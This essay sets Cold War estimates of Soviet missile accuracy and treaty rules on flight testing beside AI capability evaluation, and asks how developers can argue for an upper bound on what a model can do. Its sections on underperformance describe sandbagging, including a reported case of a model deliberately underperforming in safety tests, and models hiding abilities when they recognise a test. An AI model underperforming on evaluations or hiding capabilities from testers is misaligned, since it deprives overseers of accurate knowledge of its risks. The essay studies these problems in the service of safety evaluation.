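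Soviet engineers recorded a missile's maximum error, which is about 2.3 times its CEP, so Podvig divided the Soviet figures by 2.3 and rounded the results. The test data also come from the 6,300 km route, and he did not have the details needed to adjust them for a full-range flight. If misses grow with distance, the missiles would have been less accurate in a war than the table shows, and the error in the American estimates would be larger.

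Garthoff gives a different account of the early years. He thinks American analysts tended to underestimate Soviet accuracy in the early 1970s and then overestimated it from 1977 to 1980, perhaps partly to compensate. He drew mainly on a 1989 CIA review, before researchers could see the Kataev papers, and he may also have had older missiles in mind. For the multiple-warhead missiles that entered service from 1974, the Soviet documents are better evidence, and they show that American analysts overestimated accuracy from the start.

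Historians also disagree about Team B's influence. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits Team B with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat. Garthoff thinks its direct effect was small, and attributes the higher accuracy estimates to flight tests in late 1977 and early 1978 that went better than analysts expected. Those tests involved the modernised missiles, so they explain the figures of 220 to 280 metres well, but they less obviously explain the change from 470 to 400 metres, which concerned missiles already in service.

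Garthoff concludes that nearly all of Team B's criticisms were wrong, including its view that the SS-18 and SS-19 were more accurate than officially estimated. By Wallop's own standard, Team B therefore did worse on this question than the official estimators, who also overestimated the missiles' accuracy.

### From metres to silos

The United States kept 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos, and analysts' estimates of how many would survive a surprise attack depended largely on the estimated CEP. In 1981 the National Intelligence Estimate put the expected damage at 75 to 80% if the Soviet Union aimed two warheads at each silo, rising to about 90% by the mid-1980s. New American missiles that could strike back at Soviet silos would not be ready until the middle or end of the decade. People who feared that the Soviet Union would exploit the years before then called them a "window of vulnerability".

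The expected date of the danger moved as the accuracy estimates changed. Garthoff lists the following forecasts.

| Estimate | When Soviet missiles would seriously threaten Minuteman |
|---|---|
| 1973 | By 1982 |
| 1974 | 1981–85 |
| 1978 | 1980–81 |
| 1984–85 | Early 1990s |

Podvig repeated the calculation with the accuracy and warhead yields from the Soviet documents and the number of missiles actually deployed. He counted a silo as destroyed if the blast pressure on it reached 1,500 pounds per square inch, and he assumed that 85% of the missiles would work and that no warhead's explosion would disable another. When he used the official American figures for accuracy and yield instead, his results matched the official forecasts, so the disagreement comes from the inputs, not his method.

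Calculations using the Soviet inputs show that the Soviet Union barely reached in 1991 the capability that American intelligence had credited it with ten years earlier. The forecast of 1984–85 was therefore about right, but the exact year is less certain. Podvig notes that simple models tend to understate what an attacker can do, so the Soviet force might have reached that level somewhat earlier, although a loss of accuracy over the full range would have delayed it.

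Analysts also overestimated the strength of Soviet silos, which made the balance look even worse. They estimated that these silos could withstand 5,000 pounds per square inch or more, but the documents give 1,500 for the strongest and show that about 40% could withstand no more than 150. In 1978 American intelligence expected about 650 Soviet missiles in silos to survive an American first strike. Podvig puts the number of missiles available to retaliate in 1979 at about 300.

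The fear of a window of vulnerability also rested on a doubtful political assumption, that losing the Minuteman force would undermine American deterrence. Destroying Minuteman would still have left American submarines and bombers, which according to official estimates could destroy more than 70% of the Soviet Union's economic value by themselves. The 1973 estimate that forecast a high threat to Minuteman also said that the overall American deterrent would remain secure. A presidential commission led by Brent Scowcroft made the same point in 1983, though it still used the older, more alarming accuracy figures. Some people therefore rejected the window of vulnerability without knowing that the CEP estimate was wrong.

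The estimates still affected policy. Concern about the silos helped justify new American weapons, including the MX missile. It also changed the American position in arms control talks, according to Gordon's *CIA Downgrades Estimate of Soviet SS-19*. The Carter administration had wanted to limit the SS-18, the largest Soviet missile. Once intelligence suggested in 1977 that the smaller SS-19 was also becoming a danger to silos, the administration was willing to accept a Soviet proposal for an overall limit on land-based missiles with multiple warheads.

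### The SS-19 revision of 1985

In July 1985 the press learned that the latest National Intelligence Estimate had lowered its assessment of the SS-19's accuracy. The New York Times' *U.S. Study Finds a Soviet ICBM Is Less of a Threat* (1985) reported that the estimate of the missile's CEP had gone from 1,000 feet to 1,300. Gordon's article, which broke the story, quotes a Pentagon official as saying the CIA had raised the CEP by "better than a third", to around 400 metres. Podvig cites the historian John Prados for a much larger revision, from 0.12 to 0.21 nautical miles.

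| Account | Earlier CEP | Revised CEP |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 1,000 feet (about 305 m) | 1,300 feet (about 396 m) |
| Gordon | Not given | About 400 m |
| Prados, cited by Podvig | 0.12 nautical miles (about 220 m) | 0.21 nautical miles (about 390 m) |

The accounts disagree about the earlier estimate, perhaps because estimates varied between agencies or years, but they agree closely on the new one. The new estimate also falls within the 350 to 430 metres that Podvig found for the modernised SS-19 in the Soviet documents. By 1985 the CIA had evidently made a good estimate from remote observation alone.

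The main text of the estimate gave the CIA's view, and a footnote recorded that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's own intelligence service, stood by the earlier figure. The New York Times reports that the agencies generally relied on the same observations of Soviet tests but interpreted them differently. Another test flight would not necessarily have settled the disagreement, because it was about how to convert the sensor data into a CEP.

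A change of about 100 metres reversed the conclusion about the SS-19. A State Department official told Gordon that the missile was "no longer a silo killer", and the Pentagon official said that even two warheads gave low confidence of destroying a silo. The earlier revision from 470 to 400 metres was nearly as large, but Podvig finds that it did not fundamentally change the assessment of the Soviet force. The later change mattered more because 400 metres was still too inaccurate to threaten most silos, while 300 metres was apparently accurate enough. Similarly, an error in an AI model's score may make no practical difference until the model is close to a capability threshold.

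In 1985 the revision had little immediate effect on the wider debate, because American officials still believed that the SS-18 could destroy silos. One Pentagon official said the Soviet Union had about 3,000 warheads on SS-18s, or three for every Minuteman silo. But officials were overestimating the SS-18's accuracy too. The Soviet documents put the CEP of the modernised SS-18 at 370 metres, so it was hardly more accurate than the SS-19, and its somewhat more powerful warheads made up for only a little of its inaccuracy.

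### Scoring the estimators

Smith, a senior CIA estimator, once tried to calculate from such cases how often American intelligence was right, and found it impossible. The estimates written since 1950 contained at least 25,000 separate judgements. Most were so easy that a high score would mean little, and many others could not be checked because the facts never became available. *How good is your batting average?* (Marchio, 2016), a history of early attempts to score the estimates, quotes an estimator's remark that no question could be more legitimate or harder to answer.

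Even when an estimate can be checked, it may be hard to judge whether it was right or wrong. Smith asks how far the number of Soviet missiles would have to exceed a forecast of 500 before the forecast counted as an error. He would probably ignore an extra ten. For a CEP, how much error matters depends on the target. An estimate that is off by 100 metres could be good enough for planning the defence of a city but badly misleading about a silo.

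Caution also makes the estimates harder to score. Garthoff describes how estimators sometimes leaned towards the worst plausible case, because they thought an underestimate could bring disaster while an overestimate would lead only to unnecessary precautions. A figure that includes such an allowance is not the analyst's best guess, so it would be unfair to score it as one. But Smith observed that senior readers paid little attention to qualifications, so they could easily take a cautious figure as a plain statement of what Soviet missiles could do.

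## Arguments for an upper bound on a model's capability

A developer that plans to release an AI model needs a worst-case estimate of what the model can do, as John Foster did for Soviet missile accuracy. The developer has to argue that nobody will get more than a certain level of dangerous work out of the model. A low test score supports that claim only when combined with other assumptions.

### The stand-in argument

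Redwood Research's post on elicitation describes the usual form of the argument. A developer cannot test a model with the people who might misuse it, so it uses a team of its own testers, whom it assumes to be at least as dangerous. The post calls this team a "bounding adversary". If the team cannot do serious harm with the model, the people it stands in for presumably cannot either.

The conclusion follows only if four things are true.

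1. The proxy task is no harder than the real task.
2. The testers are at least as able as the people they stand in for.
3. The conditions of use stay the same after the test, or the developer tests again when they change.
4. Nothing made the model perform below its ability.

### Choosing the proxy task

A model that fails an easier version of a job will probably fail the job itself, so developers build proxies from simplified tasks or single parts of longer tasks. However, a task simplified in one respect can be harder in another. Meta's 2024 hacking test used small programs but allowed no tools or reasoning, so GPT-4 Turbo's failures were a poor guide to its ability. Evaluators can reduce this problem by supplying every tool a real user would have and by helping the model past steps a person could easily help with.

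A model is more likely to pass an easier task, and a pass gives the evaluator no upper bound. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound, and could not get one. The model still misread some subtle instructions and made poor choices on a separate research task, but METR concluded that it would have to develop more hard tasks before it could set a bound by testing alone.

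Anthropic had similar trouble with a test of whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could run a covert influence campaign. A helpful-only version of the model scored within the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people and partly because the test appeared saturated, meaning it could no longer tell strong models apart.

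A useful proxy must therefore be no harder than the real task but still hard enough that the model fails it. As models improve, fewer tasks meet both conditions, and those that do are closer to the dangerous tasks that evaluators cannot safely run.

### Comparing testers with attackers

Redwood Research judges whether testers are good enough by their labour and skill, as when it compares a hundred contractors with the likely pool of lone terrorists. The history of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, gives some reason for doubt. Apollo Research pointed out in 2024 that developers presumably believe a model is hard to jailbreak when they release it. But users had broken the safeguards of almost every recent model within hours or days.

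Redwood Research replies that testers do not have to outdo everyone, because they can use any better scaffold or training method that outsiders publish and so keep their lead over attackers who depend on published work. This argument is convincing for a lone attacker who uses a model through the developer's interface, but less so for a state with its own research staff. It is also weak for a model with public weights, because one skilled group could improve the model and pass the result to people who could not have done the work themselves.

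### Retesting when conditions change

Better scaffolds and training methods keep appearing, so a bound that was sound at release may be wrong six months later. Redwood Research doubts that any developer could find a stand-in for the whole machine learning research community. It suggests that developers either forecast how much new methods will add, or test under conditions somewhat more favourable to the model than those of current use and repeat the test as methods improve.

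Retesting helps only while the developer can act on a bad result. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw it, but the warning comes too late if the weights have been stolen or published. An outsider may also find an improvement between tests.

### Bounding people and bounding the model

The post separates two purposes of elicitation. "Human-bounding" elicitation estimates the most that people could get out of a model by prompting it, building a scaffold for it or training it further. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation estimates what the model itself might do if something about real use brings out dangerous behaviour that the test did not. Both use much the same techniques, but the first replaces attackers with the developer's own testers, while the second replaces the model with a version that represents the worst the original might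 do, such as one trained to stop holding back.

A developer can bound what attackers could do with a model without bounding what the model could do on its own. Suppose a model hides its hacking ability from everyone who asks for help. Attackers who are no better than the testers at eliciting the ability won't find it either, so the bound on misuse holds, but the model might still use the ability on its own. If the model hides the ability only when it recognises a test, both bounds fail, because it won't hide the ability from attackers.

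In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic discusses what its models might do on their own and argues that they are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". This is a judgement of probability, and Anthropic does not present it as an upper bound. It lists as a limitation that those capabilities might be stronger than it believes, and warns that relevant capabilities could change suddenly as models grow.

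### Ruling out underperformance

Redwood Research gives three examples of why a model might do worse in a test than in use. The model may sandbag. It may keep some aversion to harmful tasks even after the developer has trained it to help with everything. Or it may imitate how a person would do the task, even when a different approach would work better for it.

A developer can argue that helpful-only training mostly stops a model from holding back on tests. An aversion to harm would probably show up on many tasks, so training against it on some of them should remove it. But sandbagging may be limited to a few important tests and never appear in training, so the developer needs separate evidence that the model is not doing it. Redwood Research suggests three kinds of evidence, all with weaknesses.

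- *The model cannot work out how to sandbag.* The post doubts that the models of its time could sandbag selectively. That is now out of date, since Meta's Muse Spark deliberately underperformed in some of Apollo's tests.
- *Scores follow the trend set by earlier models.* A model that held back might fall visibly below the curve. But many abilities improve unevenly anyway, so a departure from the trend may mean little.
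- *The model's strengths and weaknesses look normal.* A model that fails easy questions and passes hard ones looks suspicious. If it underperforms on only a few tasks, the gap is easier to notice, and if it underperforms on many, ordinary training is more likely to remove the habit. For unusual skills, though, nobody knows what a normal score would be.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR decide that strategic underperformance was unlikely. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", and its answers made METR more confident that its evaluation results were not misleading. METR expected that extending this approach to more capable models would take considerable work. The checklist also requires outsiders to trust the developer's answers.

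A developer that cannot show that sandbagging is unlikely can try to remove it by training the model on the dangerous kind of task, then testing it on similar held-out tasks. This works only if the model also sandbagged on the training tasks and the training corrected it. If a developer has only ten tasks and trains on five, the model may sandbag on just one of the other five, and the training will not correct that.

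Training can also fail because people do not know what the model's best work looks like. Redwood Research notes that AI agents on RE-Bench checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts, so training an agent to copy the experts could make it worse. Reinforcement learning does not rely on copying, but it cannot reward the model's most effective strategies if the model never tries them. Overseers can tell the model which strategy to try, but only if they have thought of it themselves.

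Experiments with password-locked models suggest that training often recovers a model's hidden abilities. But researchers can confirm this only for abilities they have already seen, because otherwise they have no known score to compare with the result.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

The most complete public example of the stand-in argument concerns gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI published the model's weights in August 2025, after which anyone could retrain it and OpenAI could not take it back. Developers of other open models had recently estimated harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that this tests only the released version, which determined attackers can change. They tried to find the upper limit of misuse by making the model as capable as they could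 in biology and in cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement because the model was not close to OpenAI's "High" threshold there and they thought modest further training was unlikely to help much.

The researchers simulated an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget of, for example, several million dollars. They assumed this attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best internal methods to produce unreleased versions of the model that no longer refused requests and had extra training in each field.

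OpenAI had already judged an earlier model, o3, to be below High in both fields, so if the worst-case version of gpt-oss did no better than o3, it should be below High too. SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks, ran some of the biology tests.

| Tests | Worst-case gpt-oss compared with o3 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others |
| SecureBio's biology tests | Similar on average |
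| Professional-level hacking challenges | 3 percentage points lower |
| Simulated network attacks | Both scored 0% without hints |

The extra training helped much more in biology than in hacking, where most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management or giving up too soon. Other elicitation methods added at most four percentage points in hacking. But Wallace and colleagues extrapolated that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges given 367 attempts at each. They thought a well-funded attacker might manage that many attempts in a closed environment, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

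OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field. That conclusion depends on the earlier judgement about o3, which left little room for error in biology. METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold, and o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in that field. However, Wallace and colleagues expected most differences in set-up to favour gpt-oss, which makes o3's lead more convincing.

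Although the study is a serious attempt to estimate the worst case, it may also have missed some of what gpt-oss could do. Wallace and colleagues give three possible reasons: their training data was limited, their scaffolds were simple, and the model may have lacked knowledge that it could still acquire. In the model card, OpenAI describes the biology tests as designed to find the model's "upper-bound capabilities", but warns that the hacking results probably represent lower bounds.

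Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would make open models as a group more dangerous in biology. On most of the tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. The researchers had not given the other models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do, which strengthens the conclusion that gpt-oss added little. They also warned that if developers judge each release only against the one before, a series of small steps could take open models past a threshold.

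### METR's review of the study

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods before the release. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR counts five of the urgent ones as implemented and the sixth as partly addressed. The review led OpenAI to correct a biology test that had overstated performance, specify the attacker it had in mind and show how much of the improvement came from removing refusals.

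OpenAI only partly addressed one recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for High capability. It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not say what they were or how it had chosen them. Readers can therefore check that the worst-case version mostly scored below o3, but not that either model was below the High threshold.

The review was also limited. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published text. METR removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request but says this did not change its conclusions. It could recommend only what OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. It did not judge whether releasing the weights was wise.

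OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider anyone with more resources than the assumed attacker. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights. A malicious user with few resources could then benefit from retraining far beyond the assumed budget. This omission is the weakest part of the stand-in argument for an open model.

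### Safety margins

Evaluators can allow for what a test missed by adding a safety margin to the measured score. If the score plus the margin reaches a capability threshold, the developer treats the model as having crossed it. METR's example evaluation protocol recommends a margin to cover improvements the developer makes before its next round of tests and improvements outsiders make, particularly if they steal the weights. Redwood Research notes that a margin can also cover a small amount of underperformance that remains after elicitation.

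In 2024, METR tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy agent tasks to estimate how large a margin should be. METR compared the effect of OpenAI's post-training, which turns a raw model into one that follows instructions, with the effect of METR's own improvements to the scaffold.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 before post-training, simple scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4 after post-training, same scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
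| The same model with METR's best scaffold | 38% ± 6 |

METR estimated that the developer's post-training added 26 percentage points, about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR's own attempts to improve the model added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that once a developer has trained a model well to act as an agent, it is hard to improve the model dramatically, though METR still expected substantial room for improvement.

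The size of both gains is uncertain. They may be exaggerated, because METR chose tasks on which it expected these agents to differ and spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. But they may also understate the gains possible in dangerous capabilities. The tasks did not focus on those capabilities, where the developer may have left more room for easy improvement, and METR could train the model only through OpenAI's limited interface. A margin based on an average gain can also be far too small for a particular test. For example, 8 points would not have been nearly enough for GPT-4 Turbo on Meta's hacking test, where Google's Naptime scaffold raised the score by much more.

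AISI cites a gain from elicitation equivalent to five to twenty times more training compute. This gain is harder to use as a margin, because a developer would have to predict how well a model trained with that much more compute would perform. Like METR's figures, the estimate predates current models and may not apply to them.

More recent work, such as AISI's comparison of token caps, measures part of the gap on current models. METR's assessments of new models also draw on much more than its own test scores. METR (2026) based its view of Mythos 5.1 mainly on past trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, and used its own tests to complement that evidence. These methods are more relevant to current models than a margin taken from GPT-4, but they do not give developers a single allowance to add to any score.

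Anthropic also uses the term "safety margin" in its system cards, but there it refers to how cautiously a model's filters block requests, not to a correction to a capability score. The wider margin on Claude Fable 5.1 means that its filters block some harmless requests to reduce the chance of letting a dangerous one through.

### Guarantees and probabilities

Apollo Research argued in 2024 that evaluators had no principled way to measure how hard they had tried to bring out a model's abilities. Evaluators can count the hours, dollars or tokens they spent, but they can't tell from these figures how much ability remains hidden. Apollo also thought evaluations could not yet put an upper bound on capability, but it was optimistic that more people, money and time would solve such problems.

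Other researchers questioned whether evaluators could establish an upper bound even in principle. Ruling out a capability under any elicitation technique that people might later invent would require a far deeper scientific understanding of AI than anyone has. A defender of Apollo's position agreed that evaluators could not give strict guarantees and proposed probabilistic forecasts instead. Evaluators would predict a range for what a model could do after a stated amount of further work, such as $1 million spent by a motivated group over four years. If the upper end of a 95% range crossed the threshold, the developer would treat the model as dangerous.

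To make such a forecast, evaluators could measure what a known amount of elicitation achieves and extrapolate to ten, a hundred or a thousand times as much. They would also check their earlier forecasts to learn how large their errors tend to be. Sceptics expected the final probability to come largely from expert judgement, informed by trends. They thought this would improve on current practice but not solve the elicitation problem. Another view was that the attempt would be useful even if it failed, because finding that capabilities follow no reliable pattern would be a reason for more caution.

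Confidence intervals for a model's capability can be very wide. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. If a developer had set a threshold at 40 hours, the central estimate would be well below it and the upper end well above. The interval also does not account for a poor scaffold or a model that deliberately underperforms.

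Evaluators cannot guarantee an upper bound on a model's capability, so a probabilistic bound is a more realistic aim. To judge whether a stated probability of 95% is reliable, they need a record of past forecasts that they can compare with what models later did.

### What developers claimed in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both published judgements about capability thresholds between August and November 2026. Anthropic's judgements concern its CB-2 threshold, which a model reaches if it can functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons.

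| Model | Judgement | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, August | OpenAI "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability | Strong early results and expert assessments |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Critical for cybersecurity | Successes in expert-led tests |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Below CB-2, "with some uncertainty" | Weaknesses in tests run by people and by software |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September | Below CB-2 | Similar to Mythos 5.1, with several of the same weaknesses |
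| Claude Mythos 5.2, November | Below CB-2 | Poor judgement in trials with expert users |

Anthropic concludes that its models fall below a threshold because of weaknesses it observed, but it has not proved that those weaknesses would persist under better elicitation. In one automated test related to CB-2, Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to a million tokens, less than half of AISI's standard cap for cyber tasks, and a higher limit might have raised the score.

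The argument for an upper bound on Opus 5.5's capability resembles OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The reasoning is sensible, but any mistake in the assessment of Mythos 5.1 carries over to Opus 5.5.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from a biology trial in which teams of experts worked with Mythos 5.2. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model; the equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Anthropic saw "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model, but also reported that teams had trouble with the products and tools around it. The low scores may therefore partly reflect the set-up.

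Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably falls short of CB-2. But he asks how high a score would have led Anthropic to conclude otherwise, and doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. Without a score fixed beforehand, readers cannot tell how close the model came to CB-2.

Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic about a separate threshold for automated AI research. In September, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling in its pace of development that it could attribute to AI. Mowshowitz cites a later METR estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3 times. If METR and Anthropic are measuring the same thing, the central estimate is just below a doubling and the upper end is well above it, so whether the threshold has been met depends on whether Anthropic applies it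 to the best estimate or the worst plausible case.

Outsiders can check little of the evidence behind that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. In a separate evaluation of Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) said it was uncertain but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. METR (2026) also states that its work on Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

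OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that Astra's early test results were strong enough that the company could not rule out the Critical level. Without an upper bound, OpenAI tightened its security as though the model had reached that level, and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements. In separate expert-led tests, Astra then found and exploited previously unknown flaws in well-protected software. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that these results led OpenAI to conclude that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI needed only a lower bound to reach that conclusion, and the successful tests provided one.

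## Rules on how tests are run and disclosed

OpenAI decided for itself how to test Astra and how much to publish about the results. The United States and the Soviet Union also designed their own missile tests, and either country could make a missile look weaker than it was by flying it with fewer warheads or a lighter load. Their arms treaties therefore set rules on which tests counted and what flight data the other side could read, while AI developers have far more freedom to choose how they test and what they disclose.

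### Counting missiles by their best test

In June 1979, Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, a treaty to limit long-range nuclear weapons. It never entered into force, but later treaties built on its rules. One of its limits covered missiles that can send several warheads to different targets. Satellite photographs of a missile silo could not show how many warheads the missile inside carried.

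The American and Soviet negotiators agreed to count each type of missile according to its flight tests. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, published by the American Presidency Project, puts every missile of a type under the multiple-warhead limit once any missile of that type has flown with two or more independently aimed warheads. The Soviet SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 had each flown with one warhead in some tests and several in others, so every missile of these types counted toward the limit.

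Neither country could test or deploy an existing type of land-based missile with more warheads than the most it had carried in a flight test by 1 May 1979. The limit was four for the SS-17, six for the SS-19 and ten for the SS-18. The American Minuteman III had been tested with seven, but the United States had never deployed it with more than three and separately promised not to.

Other rules stopped a country from preparing a missile to carry more warheads without openly testing it with them. A country could practise the manoeuvres for aiming and releasing extra warheads without releasing anything, so SALT II limited the manoeuvres themselves. It also barred fitting a multiple-warhead missile with re-entry vehicles lighter than those it had already flown with, because lighter vehicles could have made room for more.

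The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the greatest distance it could fly before running out of fuel. A deliberately short test flight therefore did not lower a missile's official range, but a single flight beyond 600 km put it in the longer-range class.

Counting by type could overstate a country's forces, because a missile deployed with one warhead still counted toward the multiple-warhead limit. It could also miss an ability that no test had shown. The ban on testing larger loads reduced that risk, since a country would have had less reason to trust a configuration it had never flown.

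### Access to flight data

During a test, a missile radios measurements of its performance, called telemetry, to engineers on the ground. The other side can often pick up the signal, but encryption makes it unreadable. SALT II let each country encrypt its telemetry unless doing so would impede verification of the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* points out that the treaty did not specify which data verification needed, so the country running the test decided what it could encrypt.

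START, which the two countries signed in July 1991, was much more specific. Its *Protocol on Telemetric Information* gave a country 65 days after a test to hand over recordings of all the telemetry the missile had broadcast. The country also had to explain how to read the data on acceleration, stage separation and the release of re-entry vehicles. If the recordings were incomplete or unusable, it had 30 days to explain why or supply new ones. Each country could also acquire the other's playback equipment.

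The testing country also had to supply a record of the missile's acceleration, with at least five readings a second. A lighter missile accelerates faster under the same thrust, so this record could help the other side work out whether the payload was unusually light. Analysts had no such record for North Korea's Hwasong-14.

START still allowed some secrecy. A country could encrypt telemetry in tests of retired missiles and in up to two tests a year of one existing type. In those tests, it could encrypt only data about the front section, and only after that section had separated from the rest of the missile. It also did not have to explain the format of data broadcast from a re-entry vehicle. The other side could therefore learn a great deal about how much a missile could lift, but less about how its re-entry vehicles performed.

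### Throw-weight

Throw-weight is roughly the weight of re-entry vehicles and related equipment that a missile can send towards its targets. A light test payload makes a missile's range look longer, as it probably did for the Hwasong-14, but makes its throw-weight look smaller, so a country whose total throw-weight is limited by treaty has a reason to test with light payloads.

Under START, a missile type's official throw-weight was the greatest it had shown in any flight test that counted. For a new type, the U.S. State Department's *Protocol on ICBM and SLBM Throw-weight* also required the tests to show at least the throw-weight that the missile was calculated to be able to carry to a range of 11,000 km, or 9,500 km if launched from a submarine. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Throw-weight Protocol* explains that this requirement stopped a country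 from registering a figure well below the missile's real potential.

Throw-weight also affected the number of warheads that START assigned to a new type. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *START I Treaty*, that number could not be lower than

N = 0.4 × T / w, rounded down

where T is the official throw-weight and w the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle the type had flown with. A country therefore could not test a powerful missile with one small warhead and have it count as a single-warhead missile. If the front section was of a fundamentally new design, the two countries had to agree on whether the formula applied.

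The throw-weight protocol also dealt with less obvious ways in which a test could mislead.

| Rule | Problem it addressed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| The payload included everything released once the final stage was within 1,000 metres per second of its final speed | A country could drop weight just before the engine stopped, so that it would not count | The protective nose cover did not count, although a heavy one could help test extra lifting power |
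| Calculations assumed full fuel tanks and almost no unused fuel | A country could understate what the missile could carry | Each country used its own method and chose which of the missile's performance limits to consider |
| The first seven tests of a new type normally did not count | Early tests could show a throw-weight that the finished missile could not match | The countries had to negotiate a figure if deployment began before the eighth test |
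| A country had to announce two tests of a new type in advance | The other side might not have its sensors ready | A disputed figure stood until a joint commission settled the matter |

The rule on early tests protected the country being monitored. The Soviet Union often loaded its first test missiles with extra measuring equipment and flew them less than their full range. Without the rule, that equipment could have raised a missile's official throw-weight above anything it would carry in service. However, an early test still counted if its throw-weight exceeded that of the later tests by more than 20% or 250 kg, whichever was less.

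Precise definitions did not prevent every dispute. When a missile's final stage released its warheads directly, START counted the weight of that stage as well as the payload. American negotiators understood that this rule was written for one Soviet missile, the submarine-launched SS-N-23. Late in the talks, the Soviet Union declared that the SS-N-23 did not fit the definition. The United States accepted this but reserved the right to object if a new missile used a similar design.

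### What remains after New START

New START, which took effect in February 2011, reduced telemetry exchange to at most five tests a year on each side. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the two countries no longer needed such extensive flight data to check compliance because the treaty did not limit new types of missile.

New START counted the warheads each missile actually carried, replacing counts based on missile type. Inspectors could choose a missile at short notice and count its re-entry vehicles, which the host country could cover to hide their design. Counting them directly removed the need to infer a missile's load from its tests. The Joint Verification Experiment had similarly let each side measure the other's nuclear explosion at close range.

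The exchange of telemetry stopped well before the treaty expired. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. The two countries had to agree each year on how many launches to exchange data for, and Russia refused to meet to set the number. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) announced that from 1 June the United States would stop supplying telemetry too.

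New START expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that this left the United States and Russia with no legally binding limits on deploying long-range nuclear weapons. Russia said it would keep to the treaty's main numerical limits for as long as the United States did. That pledge covers the size of the forces, but does not restore inspections or the exchange of flight data.

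A 1988 agreement still requires the United States and Russia to notify each other before launching long-range missiles. In March 2026, after an American Minuteman III test, Russia's deputy foreign minister said the agreement "is working", according to B92's *Moscow admits* (2026). Advance notice helps the other side prepare its sensors, but it does not reveal the payload or make encrypted telemetry readable.

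Russia tested its new heavy missile, the Sarmat, on 12 May 2026. Liang (2026), in *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile*, counts this as only the missile's second confirmed successful full test, after at least three failures since 2022. President Vladimir Putin said the missile could fly more than 35,000 km and that its accuracy had doubled. American analysts have to assess these claims without treaty data, as they did for Soviet missiles in the 1970s.

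In November 2026 the presidents of the United States, Russia and China agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls this useful but "woefully insufficient" and notes that no negotiations on limits have begun.

### What AI developers have promised

No treaty or common rulebook specifies which test result should count. AI developers set most testing rules in their own policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* treats the result of any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model might do in real use or misuse.

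AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* accepts that tests give a lower bound but objects that "the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities". A developer needs an upper bound to release a model without extra safeguards, but OpenAI is more accurate when it describes a single test as giving a lower bound.

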